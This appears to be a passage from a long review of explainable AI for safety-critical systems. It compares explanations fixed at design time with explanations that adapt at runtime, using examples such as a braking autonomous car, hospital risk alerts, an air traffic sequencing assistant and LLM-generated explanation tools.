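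Giving everyone the same faithful explanation works best when the model is simple enough to read. The weights 0.02 and 0.10 don't depend on a reference, and anyone who has them can work out either comparison. For an opaque model, everyone can share a record of the model, the input, the references and the random seeds, and can check any explanation against it. But that record supports several faithful explanations of the same decision, and somebody has to decide which one to show the nurse.

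## The case for fixing the explanation at design time

People who want to fix explanations at design time would decide what each user sees before the hospital switches the system on. Designers would study who needs an explanation, for which task and under what conditions, and write a requirement for each role and task. A ward nurse might always see a patient compared with other ward patients, while an intensive-care doctor would see a comparison with other intensive-care patients. Neither display would change with the user's workload or experience.

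A fixed format is easier to test. If a system can choose among three lengths, three media and four moments, it can explain a decision to each role in 36 ways, and designers have to test both the versions and how the system chooses between them. If they settle on one version, they can test it with all their participants. A fixed format is also easier to teach. Nurses who see the explanation in the same corner of the screen on every shift learn where to look, and a hospital can train them on the format's known weaknesses. After an incident, an investigator can establish what the screen showed.

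This approach depends on stable roles, which much safety-critical work already has. According to the SAGE framework, sorting people into types may be inflexible but is useful in regulated industries, where rules often separate duties and jobs change little. An air traffic controller has a licence, a position and a written procedure, so a designer can learn in advance most of what the controller will be doing when an explanation appears.

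### Studying the context in advance

In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues set out a method with three steps. Designers describe the context, examine which explanation methods are technically available, and then choose the form and detail of the global and local explanations. They describe the context by four factors:

- Audience: who receives the explanation, how expert they are and how much time they have.
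- Impact: what harm the system could do, and how an explanation might help.
- Regulation: which laws apply and whose rights are at stake.
- Operation: whether the system can work, win its users' trust or obtain a safety certificate without explanations.

The audience can completely change what an explanation should contain. Beaudouin and colleagues imagine a partly automated car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver supervising it needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can take over. An investigator needs a detailed record of every subsystem, which would overwhelm the driver. An engineer could not find the fault from the driver's warning.

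In the third step, designers weigh benefits against costs. Beaudouin and colleagues count seven kinds of cost. Explanations take design work, may reduce accuracy, require stored logs, can expose trade secrets, can conflict with security or privacy, and may slow innovation. They also commit whoever gives them, because people will expect the same rule to apply in later cases. Many of these costs are hard to quantify, so the method lets designers score them as low, medium or high. The scores therefore depend heavily on the judgement of the company, which pays for the logs while other people bear much of the harm. For this reason, Beaudouin and colleagues want regulators involved. For risky systems, an independent body would review explanations along with the other safety measures and then make them binding. This only works if the explanations don't change after the review.

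Designers learn little from a role such as "operator" until they know what the operator is doing. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (Centre on Regulation in Europe, 2023) derives four operational contexts from European laws and court rulings that require explanations. These are design and testing before release; human-in-the-loop control, in which a person approves individual outputs; human-on-the-loop control, in which a person supervises and steps in when necessary; and challenges and investigations after a decision. The remote operator moves between the two kinds of control, and so needs one explanation for choosing a car and another for releasing it.

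CERRE also lists four groups of recipients and five purposes, such as letting people contest a decision. In theory this gives 80 combinations, but many don't occur in practice. For example, judges don't control live systems.

SAGE centres on the audience, which it defines narrowly as the people who receive the explanation directly. This includes the passenger, operator and investigator, but it includes the driver who hit the car only if somebody gives that driver an explanation. The setting is whatever limits the audience's ability to use and understand the explanation, including how often it appears, how quickly it must arrive and how much a person can hold in memory. The goals are the questions the audience wants answered. Ethics covers truthfulness, fairness and the energy the computing consumes. SAGE treats the limits in the setting as constraints that exist before design begins, so it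 suits designers who want to settle the format early.

### Turning the analysis into requirements

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) offers three questions for getting from a description of the context to what appears on the screen: who needs the explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it. The "who" may be developers, operators, validators such as auditors, or subjects such as patients. Operators typically know their own field well but know little about machine learning, while developers typically know machine learning well but know little about the operators' field. "What" covers whether the explanation is local or global, whether it concerns the model's behaviour or its internal workings, how much access to the model it requires, and how much time and computing it takes. "How" is a choice among numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools.

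Dhar and colleagues work through an imagined hospital model that predicts whether a patient with chronic heart failure will return within 30 days. A clinician gets a high-risk alert and must respond quickly, so the explanation should be local and concern the model's behaviour. The hospital has little computing power to spare, so they choose SHAP. The clinician sees a bar chart of the main contributions, with a recent emergency admission at +0.24, low sodium at +0.18 and high blood pressure at +0.15. A sentence below the chart states the same result.

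The sentence lists the emergency visit, low sodium and multiple prior readmissions as reasons, but the third differs from the chart's third reason. The display also doesn't show which patients SHAP used for comparison, although that choice can reverse the sign of a contribution. In a fixed display, a tester can catch both faults once and the designers can correct them for every clinician.

The framework tells designers to consider the clinician's needs, but they could still guess them wrongly. Patel proposes a process that begins with the recipients themselves and has six tasks:

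1. Identify and recruit the people who need explanations.
2. Ask them what they want to know, and group their questions by what the AI did.
3. Write the answers they need as detailed requirements.
4. Look for existing explanation methods that could meet the requirements.
5. Try the resulting explanations on the same people.
6. If these fail, write requirements for a new or modified method.

Patel's interviews about the Autopilot crashes give this approach some support, because people's roles partly predicted their questions. Seventeen of the 26 people, including all four legal experts, asked why the system had disengaged. None of the four first responders did; they asked about perception instead. One explained that emergency crews learn to park at 45 degrees across several lanes, so the software might not have recognised a fire engine at that angle, a possibility that a software designer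 might never have considered. With four people in each group, this is only weak evidence of how well roles predict questions in general.

Patel used an engineer's interview to derive the requirement that the explanation method "shall" answer why the AI failed to recognise emergency vehicles as opposed to other vehicles. A heat map alone does not meet this requirement because it does not make that comparison. Patel suggests adding examples of past scenes in which the system did recognise an emergency vehicle, so the engineer can see what was different.

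In engineering, verification checks whether a product meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements were right for the people concerned. An explanation can pass verification but fail validation. CERRE warns that transparency duties under European data protection law have sometimes become box-ticking with little connection to how people think. Patel's process guards against this with its fifth task, but the case study covered only the first four, so nobody in the study judged an explanation built from the requirements.

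### Levels of detail in a control tower

An interface for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain shows how designers can fix an explanation's format in advance to suit the time available. The airport has a single runway, and controllers must decide the order in which aircraft land and take off. An assistant called ISA (Intelligent Sequence Assistant) predicts when each arriving aircraft will land, then calculates the order that uses the runway for the least total time. Its explanations are for end users, which the European aviation regulator calls operational explainability.

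In *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025) took the structure from a psychological theory that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail. Earlier researchers had used the theory to divide information in military command systems into six levels, from a main claim that takes about 10 seconds to absorb to a full set of data that takes over an hour. Venditti and colleagues studied the controllers' tasks, adapted the levels and times, and dropped the levels that controllers found unnecessary, leaving four, each of which includes the ones before it.

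| Level | What it adds | When | Time to take it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before or during the shift | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | Immediate solution when the order changes | During the shift | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | Complete data behind the change | During the shift | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | Log of all changes in the session | After the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

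The controller first sees a magenta number on each aircraft's electronic strip, giving its place in the order. Hovering over the number shows a short text with the time the aircraft should use the runway. If two aircraft swap places, the text also identifies the other aircraft. Clicking the number opens the steps and data behind the change. The traffic overview and the log are in separate sections that also open on a click.

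The short text leaves out why the order changed, for example because an arriving aircraft altered its speed or a departing one started its engines. The sample messages give only the new times and positions, so a controller who wants the cause has to click. Venditti and colleagues chose the phrase about runway time because it was the most concise of several they considered, and that may well be the right choice for someone in a hurry.

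Reading time seems to determine the level of detail more than the theory does. The theory implies that people think concretely about an aircraft seconds from landing, yet the interface is designed to give the least detail when traffic is heaviest. The times in the table are design values, and Venditti and colleagues report no measurements of how long controllers took. By the time of their paper, controllers had tried only simple prototypes, and a test of a realistic version was planned for the end of 2025.

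### Requirements for the braking car

For the car that stopped for a cardboard figure, the three steps of Beaudouin and colleagues might go as follows, with invented times.

The designers begin with the audience. The passenger has no training and will attend to a message for perhaps three seconds once the car has stopped. The operator knows the cars well but has others waiting, so can spare only 20 seconds. The investigator has weeks and expert help. As for impact, a passenger who steps out into traffic could die, and so could a pedestrian if the operator releases a car that was right to stop. An investigator who misses a recurring weakness leaves it in the whole fleet. Regulation imposes conflicting requirements, because investigators will demand detailed records while privacy law limits how long the company may keep pictures of passers-by. Operationally, the passenger can manage without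 an explanation for a while, but the operator cannot safely release the car without one.

In the second step, the designers look at what the software can produce. It already gives every detected object a label and a position, so reporting these takes almost no extra computing. Heat maps can take much more. Dhar and colleagues note that methods that repeatedly alter the input often need hundreds of runs of the model. At 20 milliseconds a run, 500 runs take 10 seconds, which would be half the time the operator has but would make no difference to the investigator.

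The designers then choose to show the operator the camera image with an outline around the detected figure, without the heat map. A person can recognise cardboard at a glance, whereas a heat map would show only which pixels influenced the network's output. For the investigator's explanation, the main constraint is storage. Beaudouin and colleagues cite a proposal for a vehicle equivalent of the flight recorder, which could hold only the last three hours of driving. The recorder would overwrite the crash data before the investigator arrived, so the car must save the minutes around every hard stop separately. Saving only those minutes also limits how many passers-by end up in the company's files.

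| Recipient | Question | Content | Time available | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Should I stay in the car? | "Person detected ahead. Please stay seated." | 3 seconds after stopping | Voice, repeated on a screen |
| Remote operator | May this car drive on? | Live camera view, with the detected figure outlined and labelled | 20 seconds | Control-room screen |
| Accident investigator | Why did the network report a person, and could it happen again? | Saved frames, speeds and distances; the model version; heat maps with their references; tests on similar figures | Weeks | Data files and a written report |

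The passenger's message reports a detection because nobody has yet checked whether the figure is real. "Stopped for a person" would be false.

Each row can now become a requirement, such as "Within one second of stopping, the car shall tell the passenger what it detected and ask the passenger to stay seated." The company can stage a hundred hard stops on a closed track, each with a new passenger, and count how many passengers stay seated.

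### Where the table falls short

The instruction in the passenger's row can already be dangerous. If the driver behind hits the car, as in the example, and the impact damages the battery and fills the cabin with smoke, the passenger needs to get out, but the car's message is to stay seated. The designers can add a row for fire once somebody has thought of it, but they can't add one for a situation that nobody foresaw. People most need an explanation when an event is unfamiliar, as Sadeghi and colleagues argued.

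Engineers face a similar problem with neural networks, since nobody can write down everything a network should do. Beaudouin and colleagues describe one partial remedy, a "safety cage" that detects when an input lies outside the range the network can handle and switches to a procedure without machine learning. The requirements table could have a similar safeguard that drops the car's prepared message and connects the passenger to the operator if the sensors detect anything that no row covers. This works only if the car can detect what makes the situation unfamiliar. If it detects the figure but not the smoke, it will keep asking the passenger to stay.

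Roles also group together people with different needs. Dhar and colleagues concede that "the clinician" in their own hospital example covers both a senior cardiologist and an overburdened junior doctor, who may differ in how much time they have and how far they trust automation. Among Patel's interviewees, one driver of an automated car asked why Autopilot had disengaged and another did not. Designers can foresee some differences within a role, for example by showing the message on a screen for a passenger who cannot hear. But the same junior doctor may want the full chart at 9 a.m. and a single line at 4 a.m. the next day, and a requirement written for "the clinician" cannot provide for both.

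Even one person's needs can change within minutes. The operator first needs to know which of thirty cars to attend to, then whether that car may drive on, and then, after seeing the cardboard, whether other cars are about to reach the same shop. The table covers only the second question, but the questions come in a predictable order, so the designers can write a row for each.

However, the number of rows grows. For a single series of crashes, Patel's engineer needed explanations of what the system perceived, why it did not steer or brake, why it disengaged without an earlier warning, and how the company had designed and trained it. With too many rows, users can no longer learn the format, and the main advantage of fixing it at design time is lost.

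A fixed design can also become less effective over time. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that people adjust to a system as they get to know it, and that a more reliable system may attract more undue confidence. A display that kept new operators alert might not do so after six months without an error. Designers would have to test it again on experienced users, which is possible but easy to neglect once the product is approved.

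### Detail on request

Defenders of fixed formats can answer several of these objections by letting users decide how much of the explanation to open. In early consultations, the Alicante controllers wanted a brief explanation in heavy traffic and the steps behind it when things were calmer. The same arrangement would suit the hospital, where a junior doctor at the end of a night shift could read one line and act, while the cardiologist could open the chart and the underlying values.

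In the control room, the outlined camera image could be the first layer. One click might show the car's speed, its distance from the figure and the network's confidence. A second click could list other hard stops at the same place that month, so the operator would quickly see that the figure had been causing cars to stop needlessly for days. The designers can still test every layer, and operators can still learn where each one is. The software does not have to estimate the operator's workload, because the operator, who knows it better, chooses how much to see.

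Layers do not help a passenger during the 1.7 seconds of braking, however, and they contain answers only to questions the designers foresaw. They also depend on the user suspecting that a deeper layer is worth opening. An exhausted doctor is perhaps the least likely to open the deeper layers, despite being the most likely to need them. Anything that could reverse a decision therefore has to be in the first layer. In the hospital, that includes the group with which the software compares the patient.

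Making requests also takes effort when people have the least to spare. Venditti and colleagues suggest that AI could one day assess a controller's mental load and automatically deliver the most suitable level of detail. The levels would stay fixed, but the software would choose among them.

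## The case for adapting the explanation while the system runs

People who want explanations to adapt while the system runs would let the software choose what to include, how much detail to give, when to deliver it and whether to use speech, text or a picture, based on the current state of the recipient and the situation. The explanation becomes E(f, x, r, c), where the model f, the input x and the reference r are as before, and c is the explanation context at that moment, including what the recipient is doing, what they have already heard and how much time they have.

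Explanations that show more detail on a click don't help a passenger who wrongly believes the road is dry, because that passenger has no reason to ask about ice. Designers can't write a message in advance for every such misunderstanding, because each one depends on the passenger, the weather and what happened in the last few minutes. If the software could detect the misunderstanding, the passenger would get the missing fact without asking.

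### What expert systems lacked

The idea of adapting an explanation while the system runs is almost as old as explanation software. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as MYCIN, a program for blood infections, reasoned with rules that programmers had drawn from specialists, and they explained a conclusion by printing those rules. In their 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues describe why doctors rarely used these systems. MYCIN needed someone to type in each patient's data, the wards had no terminals, and a consultation took 20 minutes. Doctors also wanted better reasons for the programs' conclusions. In a ranking of 15 abilities for such programs, explaining decisions to doctors came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth.

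Printed rules often failed to supply those reasons. Under one MYCIN rule, an infection in someone who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may be fungal. The program could show the rule but contained nothing about why living there matters. Johanna Moore and William Swartout, researchers of the time, used the term "recap as explanation" myth for the belief that a program explains itself by replaying its steps.

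Brézillon, in *Modeling and Using Context* (2002), gives a subtler example. A MYCIN rule about bacterial meningitis requires, among other things, that the patient be an alcoholic and over 17. The programmers added the age condition to control the dialogue with the user, not as evidence about the bacteria, and in effect it limits the rule to adults. A doctor who asked for the rule would still have seen the age condition listed beside the medical reasons.

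Programmers who write such conditions have to anticipate every context. Brézillon notes that if they use a decision tree instead, one more contextual fact can easily double its size. Ten yes-or-no facts about a passenger and a road would produce 1,024 branches, far more than designers could test as separate messages.

Brézillon and Pomerol observed in *User Acceptance of Interactive Systems* (1996) that many expert systems seemed never to have entered real use. Looking back on their joint studies, Brézillon lists four main failures, including that the programs could not generate relevant explanations because they had no information about the context of a user's question. Brézillon's remedy was for the user and the system to produce the explanation together, which is more demanding than having the system guess what the user needs.

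Other researchers tried to supply the missing information with a user model, a record of what the software assumes about its user. The simplest kind describes a type of user. In 1984, Wallis and Shortliffe had users rate their own expertise and state how much detail they wanted, and their program adjusted its explanations accordingly. Kass and Finin (1988) preferred models of individuals and showed how a program could infer someone's beliefs by "eavesdropping" on the dialogue. GUIDON, a tutoring program built on MYCIN's rules, did something similar with medical students. It worked backwards through the rules from the patient data a student requested and the hypotheses they stated to find the rules they were not considering.

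SHERLOCK, a tutor for finding faults in electronic circuits, produced the best result from this period. Apprentices with three years' experience trained on it for about 25 hours and then outperformed technicians who had worked for ten years or more. But Gott, who reported the test in 1995, attributed the effect to realistic practice rather than to the user model. Trainees also have hours to work with such a system, while a controller has only seconds. Interest in explanation then faded along with expert systems, and researchers published little on it for about two decades.

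### A loop that decides when to explain

Recent designs often start from a control loop. Software that manages itself commonly repeats four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The MAB-EX framework replaces the last two with build and explain. As *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* describes it, the system examines its environment, analyses which factors were decisive, generates an explanation from an internal model of causes, and presents it to the user. Ideally, the system also starts this process itself when something that matters to the user happens, whereas MYCIN gave explanations only when asked.

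For the braking car, the loop might work as follows. Each step depends mainly on one model, although the software would use all four throughout.

| Step | In the braking car | Model it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Record the car's speed, the detected objects, the traffic behind, any smoke, and where the passenger is looking | Environment: what surrounds the car, and how reliable each reading is |
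| Analyse | Find that the car braked far harder than usual while the passenger was reading, so the stop probably needs explaining | User: what this passenger has seen, knows and expects |
| Build | Trace the braking command to the detection of a person between the vans, and select what the passenger lacks | System: which events in the car's software cause which others |
| Explain | Wait until the car has stopped, then speak | Past explanations: what this passenger has already heard |

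A record of past explanations can help the system keep new ones short. If the car stopped for the same cardboard figure yesterday with the same passenger on board, "Same place as yesterday" may be enough. The record also lets the software answer follow-up questions. When the passenger asks "Is it still there?", the software can work out what "it" means only if it has stored its last message. Moore and Swartout called for this ability in 1988 because the programs of their day handled each question without reference to earlier ones.

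Because the steps repeat, the software can also correct itself. If the passenger reaches for the door after hearing "Please stay seated", the car can repeat the message more firmly. If smoke fills the cabin, it can tell the passenger to get out. The fixed requirements table for this car had no row for smoke. The loop could respond to smoke without one, but only if the car has a smoke sensor and a designer has connected smoke with leaving. Designers still have to think ahead, but they can write rules for how facts combine instead of a separate row for each of the 1,024 combinations.

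The four models differ greatly in difficulty. An engineer can trace a braking command to a detection because the car's software passes one to the other, but the vision network has no similar record of what caused the detection. The user model requires information about a person the car may have first encountered ten minutes ago. Unsurprisingly, the review, which covers work up to April 2025, found that most self-explaining systems remain concepts with few practical implementations.

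### ConEX: from a raw explanation to a tailored one

*ConEX* (Khaled and Ehab, 2024) specifies in more detail what information about the context the software should hold. It divides this information into a static part, which stays the same between cases, and a dynamic part, which changes.

- Static context consists of domain knowledge, such as the fact that ice lengthens stopping distances, and system information, such as what each input means.
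- Dynamic context consists of a stakeholder model and a "cognitive context". The stakeholder model covers who the person is, what they want, and what experience has taught them. The cognitive context covers their current situation, such as their mood, company, time and weather, and their past interactions.

The software then turns a raw explanation into a tailored one in five steps:

1. An ordinary explanation method, such as LIME, produces a feature attribution for the decision.
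2. A component called the mediator fetches the context of this case and converts everything to one format.
3. A second component, the adaptor, compares the attribution with domain knowledge and removes what does not agree with it.
4. The adaptor then selects and phrases what remains for this person and situation.
5. The interface presents the result and collects feedback, which developers can use to refine later explanations.

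None of these steps changes the model that makes the decision, so developers can add them to an existing system without making its decisions less accurate.

Khaled and Ehab built a prototype that recommends films, a domain they chose because the data were available. In one example, it recommended *Lethal Weapon 4* to a user whose highly rated films were 50% action and 41% comedy. A version of LIME gave the largest positive value, 0.737, to film noir, which is not one of the film's genres. In 88.4% of test cases, the top genre did not belong to the film. The adaptor therefore kept only genres that belonged to the film and had positive values. These were comedy (0.322), action (0.312) and drama (0.062), so the first version of the explanation named comedy.

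To personalise the explanation, the adaptor added each genre's share of the user's highly rated films to that genre's score. Comedy came to 0.322 + 0.41 = 0.73 and action to 0.312 + 0.50 = 0.81, so the second version named action. For a third version, a language model wrote a paragraph suited to someone who was sad and with a partner in the morning. Khaled and Ehab assigned the moods, company and times of day at random, not from anything the prototype sensed. They also assigned people's preferences for text or images at random.

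They argue that naming action is not misleading, because action did count in the film's favour and was the more relevant reason for this user. That is defensible when recommending a film. But suppose a hospital used the same arithmetic for the ward patient whose heart rate contributed +0.60 to the risk score and whose lactate contributed +0.20. If lactate had featured in 50% of the alerts that a nurse had acted on, and heart rate in 5%, the sums would be 0.70 for lactate and 0.65 for heart rate. The nurse would read that lactate had raised the score, which is true, but heart rate had raised it three times as much.

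The ConEX prototype can also withhold a recommendation when no genre passes the first filter, an option that safety-critical systems usually lack. The user of ConEX only misses a film. A hospital that withheld every alarm it could not explain neatly would miss sick patients, and a car cannot undo braking it has already done.

In a survey, 136 people compared the three versions for three films. The comedy-style version, with no personal information, did worst on all six questions about trust. The version with the user's own percentages did best on honesty, transparency and overall trustworthiness, while the language model's paragraph did best on seeming to know about films, reflecting the person's interests and willingness to use it again. The answers showed that people like some personal detail but differ in how much. The survey does not show that anyone understood the recommender better,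 and the linear model behind the explanations reproduced only 42.9% of the recommender's choices.

### Model reconciliation and the icy road

ConEX favours reasons that match what a person already cares about. Model reconciliation, an approach from automated planning (the part of AI that computes sequences of actions), does nearly the opposite and looks for what the person is missing. The system compares its own model of the situation with the model it attributes to the person, then looks for the smallest correction to the person's model that would make its decision sensible there too.

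Suppose that on a winter morning the car is travelling at 50 km/h when it detects a pedestrian on a crossing 110 metres ahead, and it starts to brake gently at once. The passenger expected it to keep its speed and brake over the last 20 metres. On a dry road that would work, since the car can stop in 12 metres. On ice it may slow by only 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance is then

v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 1) ≈ 96 metres

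so it has to start braking almost immediately.

Planning researchers write a model as M = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩, where F is the set of facts that can be true or false, A is the set of available actions, I is the set of facts that are true at the start, and G is the goal, here to stop before the crossing. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true for it to work. In the car's model, "brake late" has the precondition "the tyres grip", which is not in I. The passenger's model does not contain this fact, so nothing in it prevents late braking from working.

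The car may hold other information that the passenger lacks, such as that a van is 30 metres behind or that the limit changes after the crossing. Adding either of these to the passenger's model leaves the late-braking plan intact. Adding the missing grip makes it fail. If P is the set of facts missing from the passenger's model M<sub>H</sub>, the explanation is

the smallest set ε ⊆ P such that the passenger's plan fails in M<sub>H</sub> + ε

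In this case ε contains one fact, and the car can put it in four words: "The road is icy."

*AWARE-RG* (Bashir, Podder and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related method to explain the security of industrial plants. It restates a result from earlier planning research that removing facts from a model never makes a working plan fail. Someone who only lacks information will therefore think that too much is possible, never too little, as the passenger does about late braking. The result also shortens the search, because a plan that fails at one level of detail fails at every finer level. The software can therefore start with the least detailed model and stop at the first one in which the plan fails. The result holds only for missing facts, since a passenger with a false belief, for instance that the brakes are broken, may think that too little is possible.

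The software still has to work out the recipient's model. The method that Bashir and colleagues build on infers it from the alternative that the person proposes. When the passenger asks "Why are we braking already, with the crossing so far away?", the software attributes to them the vaguest model in which braking later would work. A passenger who scraped ice off the windscreen that morning might ask the same question, but "The road is icy" would tell them nothing new. They would need to know that stopping takes nearly 100 metres. If the passenger stays silent, the software has no proposed alternative and has to assume one.

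AWARE-RG gives explanations to security analysts, and its running example is the system that burns off excess gas at a natural gas plant in Algeria. An analyst types in a chain of steps an intruder might take to cause physical damage. If the chain is only missing some steps, the software adds them. If the chain cannot work, the software reports the condition that blocks it, so that the plant can keep that condition in place. Each analyst's role limits how much of the plant's model an explanation may reveal.

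That limit exists because explanations that supply exactly what someone lacks can leak secrets. Bashir and colleagues describe a dishonest analyst who submits deliberately incomplete chains and pieces together the hidden model from the corrections. They evaluated their software on case studies of an industrial scenario. The software needs considerable preparation, because experts have to build the model of the plant, check how a language model has grouped its facts, and decide what each role may see.

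A car's braking software can have an explicit model of speed, distance and grip, so model reconciliation could explain why the car braked early. The vision network has no such model, so the method cannot explain why the network classified cardboard as a person. Model reconciliation also treats the system's model as the correct one. When the car brakes for the cardboard figure, a passenger who can see what it is has the better model. The smallest correction to the passenger's model that would make the braking sensible is "There is a person ahead", which is false. Designers can avoid this by having the car report only what it detected, as in the fixed message for passengers.

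### Designs that use language models

Designers no longer have to write every message, because language models can phrase almost any combination of facts for almost any reader. Information about the reader must still come from elsewhere, and recent designs obtain it in quite different ways.

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents software that adds text to SHAP charts. A developer specifies what the inputs mean, what the model is for, which language to use, and whether the reader is a general user or an expert; the software senses none of this itself. It sends these settings, the SHAP values and the chart to a language model, which generates the wording. The prompt also includes an instruction that the result is a prediction and not a diagnosis. It defines the symbols on the chart as well, because in early trials the language model had confused the average prediction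 with the prediction for the patient.

Dwiyanti and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Seven people rated how well they understood the explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Five laypeople | Two doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with text from ContextualSHAP | 3.28 | 4.2 |

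The laypeople gained most, and some valued reading the text in their own language. The doctors saw little difference between the two kinds of text and wanted the text to be short. This is a first indication at most, because the study had so few participants and collected ratings instead of testing understanding. It also supports role-based formats about as well as adaptation, since the software distinguishes only two kinds of reader and a developer chooses between them beforehand. Each text took about 15 seconds to produce, which is acceptable in a consulting room but too slow for a moving car.

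*DriveMCP* (Nadiri, Cina and Rad, 2026) describes a driver assistant that tracks other road users with a camera and a laser scanner and reads signs with a vision-language model. Other components estimate the road's grip from the weather, look up local traffic rules, and read fault codes from the car's internal network. The software stores each fact with its source and a confidence value. When its confidence in a speed limit sign is low, it advises the driver to slow down.

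The assistant uses these facts to choose a recommended speed and a two-level message. The driver gets a short instruction, such as "slow to 60 km/h", and optionally a reason, such as a changed speed limit and reduced grip in heavy rain. The assistant suppresses repeated messages and can store how much detail a driver prefers. It does not estimate whether the driver is tired or distracted, so it uses detailed information about the decision context but almost none about the explanation context.

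The assistant also decides whether to speak or intervene in the driving. It combines the time to a collision, a check on the gap ahead and any vehicle faults into a risk score *r*. Intervening is worth *r* − 0.6, and speaking is worth 0.6*r* − 0.05, where 0.05 is a penalty for tiring the driver with messages. The assistant may intervene only if the gap is unsafe and intervening is worth at least 0.2 more than speaking. With the published weights, *r* cannot exceed 1. Even when *r* is 1, intervening is worth 0.40 and speaking 0.55, so the assistant should never intervene. Yet Nadiri and colleagues report 1.8 interventions per 10 km at this setting, so the published rule cannot be exactly the one they simulated.

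The rule is explicit, so a reader can find that mismatch, which is a point in favour of the design. For every message, the assistant also records the events it detected, the components it consulted, the passages of traffic law it retrieved and the version of the rules it used. If this record also includes the software's assumptions about the driver, it largely resolves the concern among supporters of fixed formats that nobody could reconstruct an adapted explanation after a crash.

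Nadiri and colleagues tested the assistant in a driving simulator. On routes that crossed into a country with different traffic rules, it averaged 0.2 traffic violations per 10 km, compared with 0.9 for an image-and-language model working alone. The assistant also averaged 0.9 when it could not look up the rules. In another test, they simulated faulty brakes without changing the camera view. The assistant recommended 65 km/h, while the model alone recommended 78 km/h. The assistant took about 0.3 seconds to produce its advice. Nadiri and colleagues list ratings of clarity and helpfulness among their measures but report none, so the results concern the quality of the advice and not whether drivers understood the reasons for it.

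Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, come closest to detecting what the recipient expects, because passengers in their system state it. A passenger in a simulated taxi tells it, in their own words, to go faster, drive more carefully or stop. A language model restates the request for the passenger to confirm. A second model compares the car's actions with the confirmed request and determines whether they conflict for a safety reason. If they do, a third generates a sentence or two about the most important reason in the car's surroundings.

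This is a simple form of contrastive explanation, in which the passenger's request is the alternative to what the car did. It also provides a sensible rule for when the car should stay silent. A passenger who asked for a careful ride needs no explanation when the car slows gently for a red light, but one who asked it to hurry probably does.

The first language model classified 32 of 33 test requests correctly. Its only error was dangerous, because it read a request to stop as a request for a more comfortable ride. The car had no collisions in 25 simulated runs in either driving style. No passengers took part in the study. Braoui and colleagues judged the explanations themselves and found them useful when the car delayed or overrode a request, but of little value for small changes in speed.

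The third language model receives the request, the action and a summary of the surroundings. It receives nothing from inside the neural network that chose the action, so it infers a likely reason from those three inputs. That inference is probably right if the car slows 30 metres before a red light, but it would probably be wrong on the icy road, because the summary leaves out anything more than 50 metres away and has no entry for grip. When the car began braking 110 metres before the crossing, the language model would have no information about the pedestrian or the ice.

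### Can the system read the context?

This approach depends on the car having the right information about the situation and the person. For the situation, this is increasingly realistic. *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) surveys what vehicles can sense and proposes keeping it in one continuously updated record of the map, nearby road users, the weather and road surface, the traffic rules, the vehicle and its occupants, and data from roadside equipment. Wheel sensors can already estimate how slippery a road is, and cabin cameras can assess whether a driver is alert. Some cars suggest a break when they detect signs of fatigue.

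Beliefs are much harder to sense. A camera can show that a passenger is facing the windscreen but not that they have noticed the frost. The designs that adapt content most precisely rely on something the person did or said: GUIDON used a student's requests for data, AWARE-RG uses an analyst's proposed chain of steps, and the simulated taxi uses a passenger's instruction. An emergency stop usually leaves no time for any of these. The software may then have a fair estimate of how busy the recipient is but almost no estimate of what they know. That is enough to decide when to speak and for how long, but a weak basis for deciding what to leave out.

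People's knowledge also changes, sometimes because of the explanations themselves. Khaled and Ehab leave it to future work to recognize the situation automatically and keep a user's record up to date. An outdated record could be worse than none. For example, a passenger who missed yesterday's message because they were wearing headphones would not understand "Same place as yesterday".

### Does the message stay true?

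The approach also assumes that adapting an explanation keeps it true, which depends on what the software changes. Delaying a message or reading it aloud does not change its claims. Selecting among true reasons keeps each statement true but can change which reason the recipient thinks is the main one, as with the nurse who reads about lactate. Switching the reference group can even reverse the sign of a contribution, as it did for lactate, even though both versions are true.

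Rewording by a language model is riskier because it can add claims. One sample text from ContextualSHAP suggests alcohol as a possible cause of a patient's high enzyme level, although the predictive model had no data on drinking. In one example from Braoui and colleagues, the taxi's explanation is that it is accelerating to merge with traffic, although the road has a single lane in each direction.

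Supporters of adaptation can reasonably answer that software should produce a faithful record of the decision before adapting the explanation. The adapting component could then select, order and translate items from the record but add nothing to it. ConEX already separates the explanation method from the adaptor, and its prototype logs the raw explanation and the result of each later step. However, its truth check compares the explanation with facts about films, not with how the recommender works. It can confirm that *Lethal Weapon 4* is an action film, but not that the system recommended it for that reason.

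Such an arrangement would also meet much of the demand for one faithful explanation for everyone. The passenger, operator and investigator would receive different messages, but all would come from the same record, and the investigator could check each message against it. But that check would come too late for the passenger, who has to act on the message when it arrives.

Response time limits how much any of these designs can help that passenger. DriveMCP is fast, but its 0.3 seconds takes up more than a sixth of the 1.7 seconds the car needs to stop, before the passenger hears anything. Software that controls its own timing can also hold a message back. Liu and colleagues note that Android's system for cars already hides minor notifications while the vehicle is moving. For a passenger in a braking car, it may be best to delay the explanation until the car has stopped.

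## The case for giving no explanation at the moment of decision

Some researchers would give an operator under time pressure a dependable system, a clear alert and good training, and save explanations for debriefings, reports and audits.

"No explanation" here means no account of how the AI reached its output, such as a heat map, a feature attribution or a list of the alternatives it rejected. When software warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft will pass too close together, the controller still needs to know which aircraft, how soon and how close. Those facts help the controller understand the alert, so they count as an explanation under a broad definition.

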